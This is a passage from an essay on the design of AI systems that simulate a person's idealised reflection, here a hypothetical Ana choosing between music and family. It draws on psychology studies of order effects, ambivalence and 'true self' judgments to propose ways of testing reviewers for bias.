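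A designer can't assume that intelligence and effort alone would stop order from affecting a simulated Ana's judgments. Language models have also shown order effects when ranking moral principles. A delay within an online questionnaire is very different from years of reflection, though, and perhaps she would stop being affected after seeing both orders thousands of times. The designer can test this directly by running every comparison in both orders, which takes far less computation than simulating a life.

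Laura Rees and colleagues, in *The Ambivalent Mind Can Be a Wise Mind* (2013), found that people who felt emotionally ambivalent made more accurate judgments, apparently because they were more open to other perspectives. Their tasks had correct answers, so this doesn't mean that an ambivalent Ana would make a better choice between music and family. But it does suggest that if an AI resolved her conflict first, so that she could think more clearly, it might make her worse at learning the facts that bear on it. It would be safer to let her stay torn while she finds out how her children feel or what her commissions will pay, and to look for a resolution afterwards.

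### Who picks the real self

Someone still has to decide which of the simulated Anas reflection has improved and which it has distorted. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied how people make such judgments. In one of their examples, a devout Christian believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men, and observers have to say whether his belief or his desire belongs to his true self.

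When a man's considered beliefs conflicted with his deep feelings, people's own moral values influenced which side they saw as his true self. Liberals and conservatives tended to choose different sides, and swapping which side was the belief and which was the feeling didn't remove the pattern. More generally, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered good.

This complicates any procedure that extrapolates people as they wish they were. Nearly everyone agrees that Fred without his hatred is closer to the real Fred, but, as with Harriet's sadism, they may agree mainly because they think hatred is bad. A designer who spends every evening at work may think that a simulation of Ana that chose music finally became herself, while a colleague with small children may think the same simulation went wrong. Both could sincerely believe that they were judging only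 how well she had reflected.

Designers can't avoid this by asking Ana's friends, because her friends have values too. Designers could write down in advance what would count as a distortion, such as a result that depends on the order of the arguments, and apply the same tests whichever life she chose. They could also show each reviewer a copy of the record with the two lives swapped, so that the same steps lead to the opposite choice. If a reviewer approves of one record and rejects the other, they are judging Ana's choice rather than how she reached it.
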